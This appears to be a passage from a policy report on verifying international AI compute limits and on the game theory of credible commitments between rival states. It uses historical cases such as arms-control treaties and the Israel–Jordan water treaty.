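| 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 9–10 months |
| 10²⁷ | Almost 8 years |

Published proposals span this whole range. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, of which four set a strict limit: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A site that inspectors could easily miss could break the lowest of these limits in about three days, but would be too slow to be useful for breaking the highest.

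### Finding out what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing, preferably without learning the operator's secrets.

Chips could keep the most detailed records. A chip with the right security features would run only approved system software and would sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. But the chip would be hard to trust, because its manufacturer may belong to the country under inspection and because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

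Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing chips. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and software then checks whether the sample fits the declared work. The strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring at a simpler point, using a gateway that hashes and time-stamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those hashes. The gateway would probably also help with falsified logs and stolen weights, but so far it is only a schematic design.

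Sensors can also measure how much electricity a chip uses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test with a sensor clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. Software learned the pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised. When run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

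These results are excellent, but they come from a single chip running a small model. If every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre had the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for many alarms at once, which a large training run would probably cause. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. The method also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Incomplete recordings usually cause constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but corrupted recordings can make the monitor miss forbidden training without any warning.

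Kimpson summarises two other tests from 2026, in which software learned from examples of forbidden work instead. The software recognised AI training with 97% accuracy in one test and 98% in the other. Detection fell below 50% when the training was disguised in some ways the software had not seen, although a second check recovered most of the loss in one test.

### Recomputing a sample

None of these sensors can show that a declared training run really produced the declared model. For that, inspectors can repeat part of it:

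1. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data and code used in between.
2. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
3. A small computing centre that both sides trust starts from one saved copy and repeats the training up to the next.
4. If the result is close enough to the copy the operator saved, the interval passes.

The inspector can save computation by repeating only a random sample of the intervals. If a share f of the intervals is false and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 5% false intervals, 60 repetitions give a 95% chance. With 1%, the inspector needs about 300 repetitions for the same chance. These figures assume that repeating a false interval always exposes it, which is optimistic. Repeating an honestly reported interval can give slightly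 different results because of random behaviour in the hardware, and researchers have only partly tested the defences against forged records.

The other obstacle is the trusted centre, which would hold the operator's weights, data and code, all far more sensitive than a chip count. The operator would have to control everything that leaves the centre, and the inspectors would have to be sure the machines inside were genuine. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a method that needs no code. Inspectors could make sure groups of, say, 128 chips have only slow connections to the outside. Each group could still answer users' text questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This method works less well for images and video, and it may fail as developers learn to train models over slow connections.

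### Asking people

The last three of the six layers rely on the staff. Large projects have many potential witnesses. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, respectively. A formal whistleblower programme could give employees regular meetings with inspectors, rewards and a promise of asylum. Interviews can also draw information from people who did not intend to reveal any, since a large group will struggle to tell the same false story. The parties can agree on the questions beforehand to protect other secrets.

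Intelligence gathering does not require the other side's cooperation, which makes it both the most available and the most hostile way to check a commitment. Governments find it hard to use the findings in public because showing the evidence may expose its source.

Methods that rely on staff are cheap and familiar, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research. Staff still make the technical methods stronger. For example, many people at a chip manufacturer would normally notice tampering with a chip's design, and they could report it.

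Scher and Thiergart estimated the development time for most of these methods.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical count | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Recognising permitted work by power use and similar signals | High | Under 2 years |
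| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Recomputing samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A secure processor attached to each AI chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

The estimates, which date from November 2024, describe how long the work would take, so the two years since then do not mean that the quicker methods are ready. Kimpson found no earlier experiment testing whether external sensors could recognise permitted work when the operator was trying to hide something else.

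### Checking a 90-day training run

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.776 million seconds). The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

An inspector has to confirm all four figures because the formula multiplies them, so a 10% error in any one changes the total by 10%.

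| Declared figure | How to confirm it | If the true figure were | The total would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | Count them and compare factory records | 110,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 10¹⁵ operations per second | Identify the chip and the precision of its arithmetic | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% utilisation | Repeat samples of the work and measure power use | 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | Compare sensor readings with time-stamped records | 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

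Small errors also compound. If all four figures were really 10% higher, the total would be 46% higher, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶.

The manufacturer publishes a chip's peak speed, but many AI chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so the inspector also has to know which kind of arithmetic the company used. Utilisation is the hardest figure to check. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from under 1% to around 90%, and there is no simple way to measure it. For the same chips and the same 90 days, the total could therefore be anywhere from under 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

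This uncertainty could hide a second training run. One of the accounting methods in Baker and colleagues works backwards from the declared operations to the chip-hours they should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

The company had 100,000 chips for 2,160 hours, or 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the declared run would have used all of them. But if a skilled team could have reached 50%, the run needed only 173 million. The other 43 million would be enough for an undeclared run of about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The company may simply have been inefficient, so this does not prove that it cheated, but without further evidence the inspector cannot certify that it kept undeclared work under a limit of 10²⁵ operations.

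The parties also have to agree on what counts as an operation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The company would exceed a limit of 1.2 × 10²⁵ only if repeated calculations count.

### Why compute is easier to count

Compute leaves physical traces because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which draw a lot of power and give off heat. Almost all the most advanced chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Data and algorithms are harder to track because they take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure by itself.

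An inspector can establish that a company trained a model on biological data, but not what the company intends to use the model for, because the same model might help design a vaccine or a weapon.

Small-scale research on algorithms is also hard to count, because each project uses so little compute. A hundred chips of the kind in the example, working for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 10²³ operations. An error of only 1% in the 90-day total would hide 30 such projects, any one of which might halve the compute needed to train the next model. Covering this research in an agreement would require monitoring university laboratories and perhaps home computers.

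Compute is easy to count, but a total such as 3 × 10²⁶ operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. As algorithms improve, a training run that stays under a fixed compute limit will produce a more capable model each year. A government could therefore keep its promise and still build the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

### Is verification ready enough?

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Most of the methods still require years of research, but inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a foreign expert can read the code if no sensor can recognise forbidden training.

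Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the near term. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Only the methods based on people are close to ready, and it is unclear how reliable those methods are.

These positions differ mainly in the reports' assumptions about how much access governments will grant, which depends largely on politics. The United States and China have not yet published a shared definition of an incident, so they are unlikely to let each other's experts read the code of their best models any time soon. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the known methods technically sufficient for declared and newly made chips, since inspectors could shut a site down as a last resort. But they leave out legal and sovereignty obstacles, and do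 not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Waiting for better methods also makes the limit harder to check. As algorithms improve, the limit has to fall to prevent the same dangers, which brings it closer to a level that small hidden sites could exceed. Early agreements could therefore set a high limit, check it with chip counts and interviews while these still work, and add sensors later. However, a government that relies on a weak check may keep to the limit while its rival breaks it, and poorly designed monitoring devices could be used for spying.

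The evidence favours starting with a high limit. Counting chips at large declared sites is feasible now if governments allow it, and a hidden site would need years to exceed 10²⁷ operations unless it were very large. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is not yet practical, because nobody can reliably find the sites that could exceed it. Limited funding partly explains this gap. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure monitoring hardware, and $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related work. At the lower end, that funding would buy about a few hundred AI chips.

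### Stating the checking method in the record

Each item in a record should include a method for checking it, or a statement that none exists. Otherwise, someone who reads five commitments in the same format may assume all five are equally reliable. The entries below are invented examples.

| Item | Entry on checking |
|---|---|
| Incident notification | The parties will exchange test messages each month. No method exists for finding unreported incidents inside a party's laboratories |
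| Testing before release | An evaluator accepted by both parties will confirm that the tested and released models match. The parties have not agreed on whether the tests are adequate |
| Human control of military use | No method exists. Each party relies on the other's published policy |
| Security of model weights | A third party will test the defences and report only a pass or a fail |
| Limit on training compute | Inspectors will count chips at declared sites and recompute samples. These checks cannot rule out a hidden site of up to 100,000 chips |

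For compute, the entry should also list the chips that count, the arithmetic precision, the treatment of repeated calculations and the margin of error. A limit of 10²⁶ with a margin of 50% is a different commitment from the same limit with a margin of 5%.

The parties also need to decide in advance what happens when a result is unclear, as with the 43 million unexplained chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, from requesting clarification, through investigating more closely, to temporarily pausing the chips concerned. A body that meets in private, like the Standing Consultative Commission, could handle the early steps.

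Negotiators may be reluctant to write "no method exists" because it makes a commitment look weak. But if they left the entry on military use blank, a reader in five years might see that nobody had reported a violation and conclude that both sides had complied, even though nobody had been able to check.

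## Why would a rival believe a commitment when interests partly conflict?

A government that cannot check a commitment still has to decide whether to rely on it. It can start by asking what the other side would gain from lying. Economists first studied this question for statements that require no sacrifice, bind nobody and cannot be verified, which they call cheap talk. Political scientists have since applied their answers to promises between states.

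### What cheap talk can convey

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much one party can tell another when their interests only partly agree. Their model fits an AI warning quite well. Suppose State A has found a flaw in an AI model that both countries use. Its seriousness, m, is somewhere between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only A knows it. A sends a message, and State B then decides how much effort, y, to put into its defences. B wants its effort to equal m. A wants B to do a little more than that, so A's ideal is m + b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal:

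- B's loss = (y − m)²
- A's loss = (y − m − b)².

A cannot credibly report the exact number. If B believed the report, A would add b to it. If B subtracted b, A would add 2b, and so on. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that vague messages avoid this problem. If B interprets every message as one of a few broad ranges, A can exaggerate only by claiming the next range, which may overstate the number by more than A wants.

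This works if A, at the boundary between two ranges, doesn't mind which one it reports. B responds to each range with its midpoint. Call the boundary a, the length of the range below it w₁ and the length of the range above it w₂. A's ideal at the boundary is a + b, which must lie equally far from both midpoints:

b + w₁/2 = w₂/2 − b, so w₂ = w₁ + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.05, the difference is 0.2, and three ranges fit between 0 and 1. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992) calculated the cut-points as 0.133 and 0.467 in a later article also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*.

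| A's message | True seriousness | B's effort |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Moderate" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Serious" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If the true value is 0.12, A would like an effort of 0.17. Saying "minor" gets A an effort of 0.07, and saying "moderate" gets 0.30, which is further from 0.17, so A tells the truth. Four ranges would not fit because the additional lengths alone would total 1.2, more than the whole scale. If b is 0.25 or more, even a second range does not fit, and A's messages convey nothing.

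B loses little from the vagueness, because three possible messages still cut its average squared error by about 80%, from 0.083 to 0.016. Rivals who agree on a three-level scale for incidents may therefore learn more than rivals who ask each other for a precise score that neither would believe.

The ranges are narrowest for messages that go against the speaker's interest. A wants more effort from B, so A's most precise message is "minor". A government that reports its own accident would probably want the other side to react less, so its most precise message would be "serious".

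B may still not listen, because the model always has another equilibrium, called babbling, in which B ignores every message and A might as well send nonsense. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to lie, but it may be more natural between rival governments that have each caught the other lying.

### What the model leaves out

The model has one speaker, one message and one subject. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) surveys models that relax these assumptions, and most of the changes let the parties communicate more.

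A speaker who reports on several subjects may be able to rank them credibly. For example, B might believe State A's claim that one flaw is worse than another, even if B would not believe a figure for either. If there are several informed speakers, B can compare their reports, and all of them may tell the truth if their biases are small enough. Extra rounds of talk or a mediator can also help.

Third parties can add a different kind of credibility. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, argues that a state's declared support for a smaller partner is credible even if the state gives up nothing by declaring it, because support may embolden the partner to take risks the state would otherwise not want. However, Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, regards earlier work based on modified versions of the Sobel–Crawford model as only suggestive for international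 crises. In a crisis, each side wants to look as resolute as possible, whereas State A in the example wants only a slightly stronger reaction.

For AI agreements, the model's biggest omission is commitments about future actions. It covers only facts the speaker already knows, such as "We found a serious flaw." A speaker that says "We will not train a model above the limit" can later change its mind.

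Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for such promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. They illustrate the tests with two standard games, relabelled here for two AI powers. Each number is what one power receives.

| Game | Both hold back | It holds back, rival races | It races, rival holds back | Both race |
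|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each power does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a promise to hold back is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. In the stag hunt, each power prefers to hold back if the other does, so the promise is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, since a power that secretly planned to race would also want its rival to hold back (for a payoff of 8 instead of 7). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

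Even in the stag hunt, a power has to be very confident that its rival will keep the promise before relying on it. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected value of 9p and racing has an expected value of 8p + 7(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above 87.5%.

Whether the AI race resembles the first game or the second depends on what governments believe. A government that expects the winner to lose control of its own system has good reason to hold back if others do, but one that expects the winner to dominate the world needs some other reason to keep a promise.

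### When the risk of being caught is enough

Fear of detection can supply that reason. Suppose cheating gains a government g if nobody detects it and costs it L if somebody does. With a detection probability of p, cheating does not pay if

(1 − p) × g ≤ p × L, or p ≥ g/(g + L).

The formula assumes that a government that gets caught also loses what it gained. If the government has already trained the forbidden model and can keep it, the condition becomes p ≥ g/L, which is harder to meet. The following table uses L = 30.

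| Gain from cheating (g) | Detection needed if the cheat loses the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 33% |
| 90 | 75% | Impossible (300%) |

Mediocre inspections are enough to deter cheating when the gain from it is small. If the gain is large, inspectors have to be good and catch cheating early, because even certain detection would not deter a party that keeps a gain of 90 and faces a penalty of 30.

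False alarms also raise the required detection rate, because a government has less to lose by cheating if it might be penalized even when it complies. If an honest government has a 10% chance of being penalized by mistake, the required rate rises from 25% to about 33% for the smaller gain and from 75% to about 78% for the larger one.

Many sceptics of AI agreements believe that g is enormous, because the first country with a far superior AI system could gain a lasting military and economic lead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model on this kind of assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In this model, the danger increases with the number of teams, how much each would hate to see another win, and how much they know about each other's capabilities. This suggests that exchanging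 information does not always make rivals more careful.

One reply to the sceptics is that a cheating government shares the danger. If a hidden training run has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which that government would lose 500, its expected gain from cheating drops from 90 to 40, and the probability of detection needed to deter it falls from 75% to 57%. This only helps if the government believes the risk is real.

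Another reason to believe a commitment is that a big violation takes time, which gives inspectors more chances to discover it. If they have a 20% chance of discovering a project each month, and each month is independent of the others, their chance of discovering it within seven months is 79%. But a site hidden well enough to escape inspectors in January will probably escape them in February for the same reason, so the real chance is probably lower.

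The parties can also make g smaller. In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield found that AI developers have more reason to cooperate when they gain less by defecting from a cooperating partner and lose less if the partner defects. Governments could reduce both the gain and the loss by sharing some of the benefits of advanced AI, or by allowing enough research that the victim of a violation could catch up.

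These replies probably make g smaller than sceptics fear, but they do not address the penalty. A country with a decisive lead would have little to fear from sanctions, so L could shrink just as g became large. A compute limit therefore has to give the other parties time to respond before the forbidden run finishes. A country's decision to cheat also depends more on the gain it expects than on the real gain, and its rival has to guess what it expects.

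### Signals that cost a cheat more

A government can make a promise more credible by doing something that a government planning to break the promise would not find worthwhile. Sobel's survey illustrates this with the economist Michael Spence's example of education. An employer can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as able workers find degrees easier to get than others do.

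Suppose a reputation for compliance is worth 20 to any government. A compliant government would lose 5 by admitting inspectors to its data centres, mostly in secrecy, while a cheating one would lose 30 because the inspectors would find its hidden training run. Only the compliant government would admit them. If both governments would lose 15, both would admit inspectors, and their rivals would learn nothing. Even a large sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless a cheating government would lose more by making it.

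A government that refuses inspectors may not be cheating. Sobel describes the reasoning for treating silence as a bad sign when others can verify the evidence. The party with the best evidence shows it, the party with the next best shows its own to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. But this reasoning assumes that showing the evidence is harmless. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that refuses inspections to keep a big power guessing whether it has weapons of mass destruction. This ambiguity can take the place of real weapons, so some governments in the model refuse because they have none. A government might keep outsiders away from an unimpressive AI programme for the same reason.

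*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by paying upfront, for instance to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are the political penalties they face at home if they do not follow through. A president who promises on television to stop a dangerous training run spends nothing by making the promise, but may lose votes by letting the run continue.

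Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops both costs money and makes a state more likely to win a war. In his model, unlike in models with only one of these effects, a state may bluff by mobilising. Even an expensive act is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it looks.

The evidence on audience costs is mixed. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises a few years later and found little sign of such costs. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to commit them to acting, and the public cared more about whether the policy was good than about whether the leader had carried out the threat.

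An audience also has to know about the promise and want the leader to keep it. The Chinese government has not published the agreement on human control that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, so no Chinese audience can object if Beijing ignores it. Americans could object, since Bessent spoke about it on television, but many may care more about staying ahead of China, which he promised in the same interview.

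Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this research to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They added two categories to sunk costs and tied hands: costs that the signaller pays in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision not to release an early version of its Claude model before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic gave up a possible head start, which a company that cared only about winning would have wanted to keep. But outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was showing restraint or its product wasn't ready, and a rival that suspected the product wasn't ready would not be reassured.

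### Small steps and conditional promises

Rivals can also build trust by risking a little at a time. In the earlier example, a gain of 90 required a 75% chance of detection. Suppose the parties divide the agreement into ten steps, and cheating on any one gains only 9. If L is still 30, because a cheat would forfeit the remaining steps, the required chance of detection drops to 23%. It rises again towards the end, when fewer steps remain to lose.

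An untrustworthy state will gladly take a small first step if this lets it cheat on something bigger later. Andrew Kydd analysed this problem in his work on trust between states, including the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. To build trust, a step has to involve enough sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would refuse it, yet be safe enough that a trustworthy state would risk it. Kydd argued that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West with steps of this kind. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, which a leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do.

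Test messages on an AI incident channel show that the equipment works, but they are too easy to send to show good faith. A prompt, voluntary report of an embarrassing accident would be much stronger evidence. Cooperating in small steps suits AI incidents and chip counts better than training itself, because a single successful training run could deliver most of the advantage the rivals are competing for and cannot be split into smaller steps.

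Many promises depend on what the other side does. Each party undertakes to hold back as long as the other holds back, and to race for good if it does not. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation pays 7 in every round, while cheating pays 8 once and 6 afterwards. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the promise is worthwhile when

7/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 6δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5.

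The arrangement therefore works if both sides expect the contest to continue for a while. If one side thinks the next model could decide the contest, its δ falls below one half and the threat of future racing no longer deters it. The two governments could also disagree about how long the contest will last, and the one that expects it to last longer would wrongly expect the other to hold back.

A conditional promise is also credible only if a rival can check whether the condition is met. In 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union could each see whether the other was still observing the expired Interim Agreement. But a rival cannot verify whether Anthropic has the "significant lead" on which its policy on pausing depends, so it cannot rely on the promise or prove a breach.

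### Declarations that bind in law

A government can sometimes bind itself in law without the other side's agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 its president and ministers said publicly that France would move its tests underground after that year's series.

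In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the Court held by 9 votes to 6 that these statements had legally bound France. A public declaration can legally bind a state that intends to be bound by it, even if no other state accepts it or offers anything in return. Since Australia and New Zealand had in effect obtained what they wanted, the Court did not decide whether the tests had been lawful.

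The exact wording proved important. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to revive the case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

Later practice made it harder to treat a casual remark as binding. In a 1986 border case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court held that a statement by Mali's president in an interview had not bound his country, because the two states could have made an ordinary agreement. In 2006 the International Law Commission concluded that a declaration binds a state only if it is clear and specific. It also concluded that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make a binding declaration because of the office they hold. Other officials can do so only within their own field and with the state's authorisation.

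Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement would very probably fail these tests. He is a treasury secretary who was speaking about military affairs in an interview, and he described the rule in three different ways. The two governments also could have signed a text but did not. A formal declaration by either president that no AI system will decide to launch a nuclear weapon would have a far better chance of passing.

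The rule applies to states, so it does not make a company's public promise binding. The rule also has no enforcement mechanism of its own. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and either could refuse to appear. Still, a binding declaration gives a rival more assurance than a political one, because a government that breaks it has broken the law and can no longer say it only changed its policy.

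### Does a record of compliance show that a promise is credible?

Suppose the United States and China exchange incident warnings for five years without a violation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give strong reasons to doubt that this record should make either country more willing to believe the other's promise to limit training compute.

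They were answering what they called the managerial school, whose leading members included the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. That school had observed that states keep most of their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. It blamed most violations on unclear wording, lack of capacity and changed circumstances, and proposed consultation, technical help and openness as remedies.

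Because states choose what to commit to, a high rate of compliance may mean that they avoid treaties they would be tempted to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She attends concerts there and in a rival district that has kept up its support for music, hears about equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

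Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country's largest planned training run is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a limit of 10²⁷ has no depth, and the country will comply without changing its plans. A limit of 10²⁶ would force it to cut the run by 80%.

Their model shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for some time. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%. As the cuts become deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

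Downs and colleagues found that arms control during the Cold War was mostly shallow. The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze land-based launchers at about their existing number, and SALT II would have allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50–70%. Deeper treaties had more compliance problems. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s allowed the United States to convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but the ships came to nearly 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Unclear wording could explain some disputes about naval bases, but it could hardly explain ships that exceeded their weight limit.

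Both schools cite the case of oil tankers as support, and it may be the most useful case for AI. For decades, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. From 1978 a new convention required separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see the tanks, which supports the managerial school's emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. A rule about chips has the same advantage over a rule about what a developer does with them, if someone can impose a comparable penalty.

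The managerial school replies that openness deters by itself, because a state that expects to be discovered also expects to gain less by cheating. The deterrence formula supports this only in part. If being caught brings no loss (L is zero), the chance of detection (p) has to be 100% to deter cheating. Openness alone can work at a lower chance of detection if cheating is expensive to begin with, as building a secret data centre would be.

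A second reply is that some deep agreements have lasted without formal penalties. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons, and the START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was changing so much that Moscow might have made large cuts anyway. They may be right, but this makes their theory difficult to refute. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so a defender of the theory can reclassify as shallow any deep agreement that survives without punishment.

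Beth Simmons's *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998) reviewed the field when this debate was still young. Two years later she published a test based on the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting certain foreign payments. Governments that had accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions afterwards, which suggested that the commitment had changed their behaviour. Jana von Stein re-examined the question in 2005 and attributed much of the difference to the kind of government that accepted the rule. As with reservations to human rights treaties, researchers could not observe what the same governments would have done under another arrangement.

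Von Stein's result weakens the case that commitments restrain governments, but a rival can still learn from them. If governments that intend to comply are more likely to sign, a signature is evidence of a government's intentions, and it is stronger evidence when the obligation is demanding. Five quiet years on the incident channel would therefore give Washington and Beijing very little evidence about whether the other would comply with a compute limit if all the warnings had been harmless, but more if even one had embarrassed its sender.

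## When should a disagreement be written down, and in what form?

Negotiators who cannot agree may record both positions, as the United States and China did in 1972, or choose wording that each side can read its own way. Diplomats call such wording constructive ambiguity. It differs from a misunderstanding because the negotiators know they still disagree.

### What vague wording can buy

*The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, by Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, describes how Israel and Jordan used constructive ambiguity in their 1994 peace treaty. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights. Israel preferred fixed quantities from specified places because it feared that a general right would support larger claims later. Late in the talks, the negotiators found the phrase "rightful allocations". This gave Jordan a word close to "rights", and the treaty tied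 the phrase to amounts listed in an annex, which gave Israel its fixed quantities. The phrase may well have saved the treaty, because water was the last and most contentious issue in the talks.

Vague wording can also protect negotiators from opposition at home. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that some ambiguities in the water agreement let each government present it differently to its own public, which defused opposition. Other ambiguities left room to change the water supply in a future crisis without renegotiating the treaty.

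Finally, ambiguity can give the parties time to become less hostile. The political scientist Noel Anderson, quoted by The Royal Gazette, argues that in Northern Ireland it gave both sides time to come to believe they could pursue their aims without violence.

Whether these benefits justify the risk depends on what later disputes cost. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to a government, and vague wording raises the chance of signing it from 50% to 80%. If clear wording would cause no later disputes, vague wording is better when

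0.8 × (100 − D) > 0.5 × 100, or D < 37.5,

where D is the expected cost of disputes about the vague passages. If there is a 50% chance of one dispute, vague wording is the better choice as long as that dispute would cost less than 75.

### Who pays for the water?

The water annex, reproduced in USIP's *Treaty of Peace Between the State of Israel and the Hashemite Kingdom* (1994), commits the two countries to "cooperate in finding sources" of another 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year for Jordan. It does not specify who would pay for this water. A joint committee was to produce a plan within a year.

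The question of payment arose again within three years. According to the news agency JTA, Jordan had assumed that Israel would pay for desalination plants, while Israel had assumed that the two countries would share the cost. In 1997 Israel agreed to supply water at about 2 cents per cubic metre, when the usual price was 33 to 55 cents. The two governments still disagreed about how to approach desalination, and the projects stalled.

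A worse dispute followed in March 1999, after a very dry winter. Israel's water commissioner told his Jordanian counterpart that Israel planned to cut its supply to Jordan by 40%, and the Jordanian left in a rage after five minutes. The treaty had no rule for droughts. Jordan's prime minister insisted on full implementation, its parliament debated and rejected a motion to cancel the treaty, and its government asked the United States to help. Israel eventually gave way, apparently after Jordan threatened to break off official relations, according to Dombrowsky's *Water Accords in the Middle East Peace Process* (2003).

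The negotiators left out a drought rule. Each government read the gap in its own favour, and they settled the matter by threats and mediation. If the negotiators omitted the rule to allow flexibility, the omission did not work as intended.

Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, examined how the two countries carried out the agreement. He found that the cost of clarifying a vague passage rises sharply when politics and rainfall are unstable, because the parties then see more at stake than the water itself. The cost rises unevenly, and a disagreement that passes a certain threshold can quickly become a conflict. In the calculation above, a dispute that would have cost 20 in a quiet year might cost 150 in a crisis, which would make the vague treaty the worse choice.

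Yet the agreement survived. INSS's *Thirty Years of the Peace Agreement with Jordan* (2024) calls water cooperation an exceptional success in an otherwise cold relationship, and notes that Israel later sold Jordan more water than the treaty required. Ambiguity helped produce a treaty that has lasted more than thirty years, but it also caused at least two disputes. A sentence on costs and another on droughts might have prevented them, if the negotiators could have agreed on those sentences.

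### When did the IRA have to disarm?

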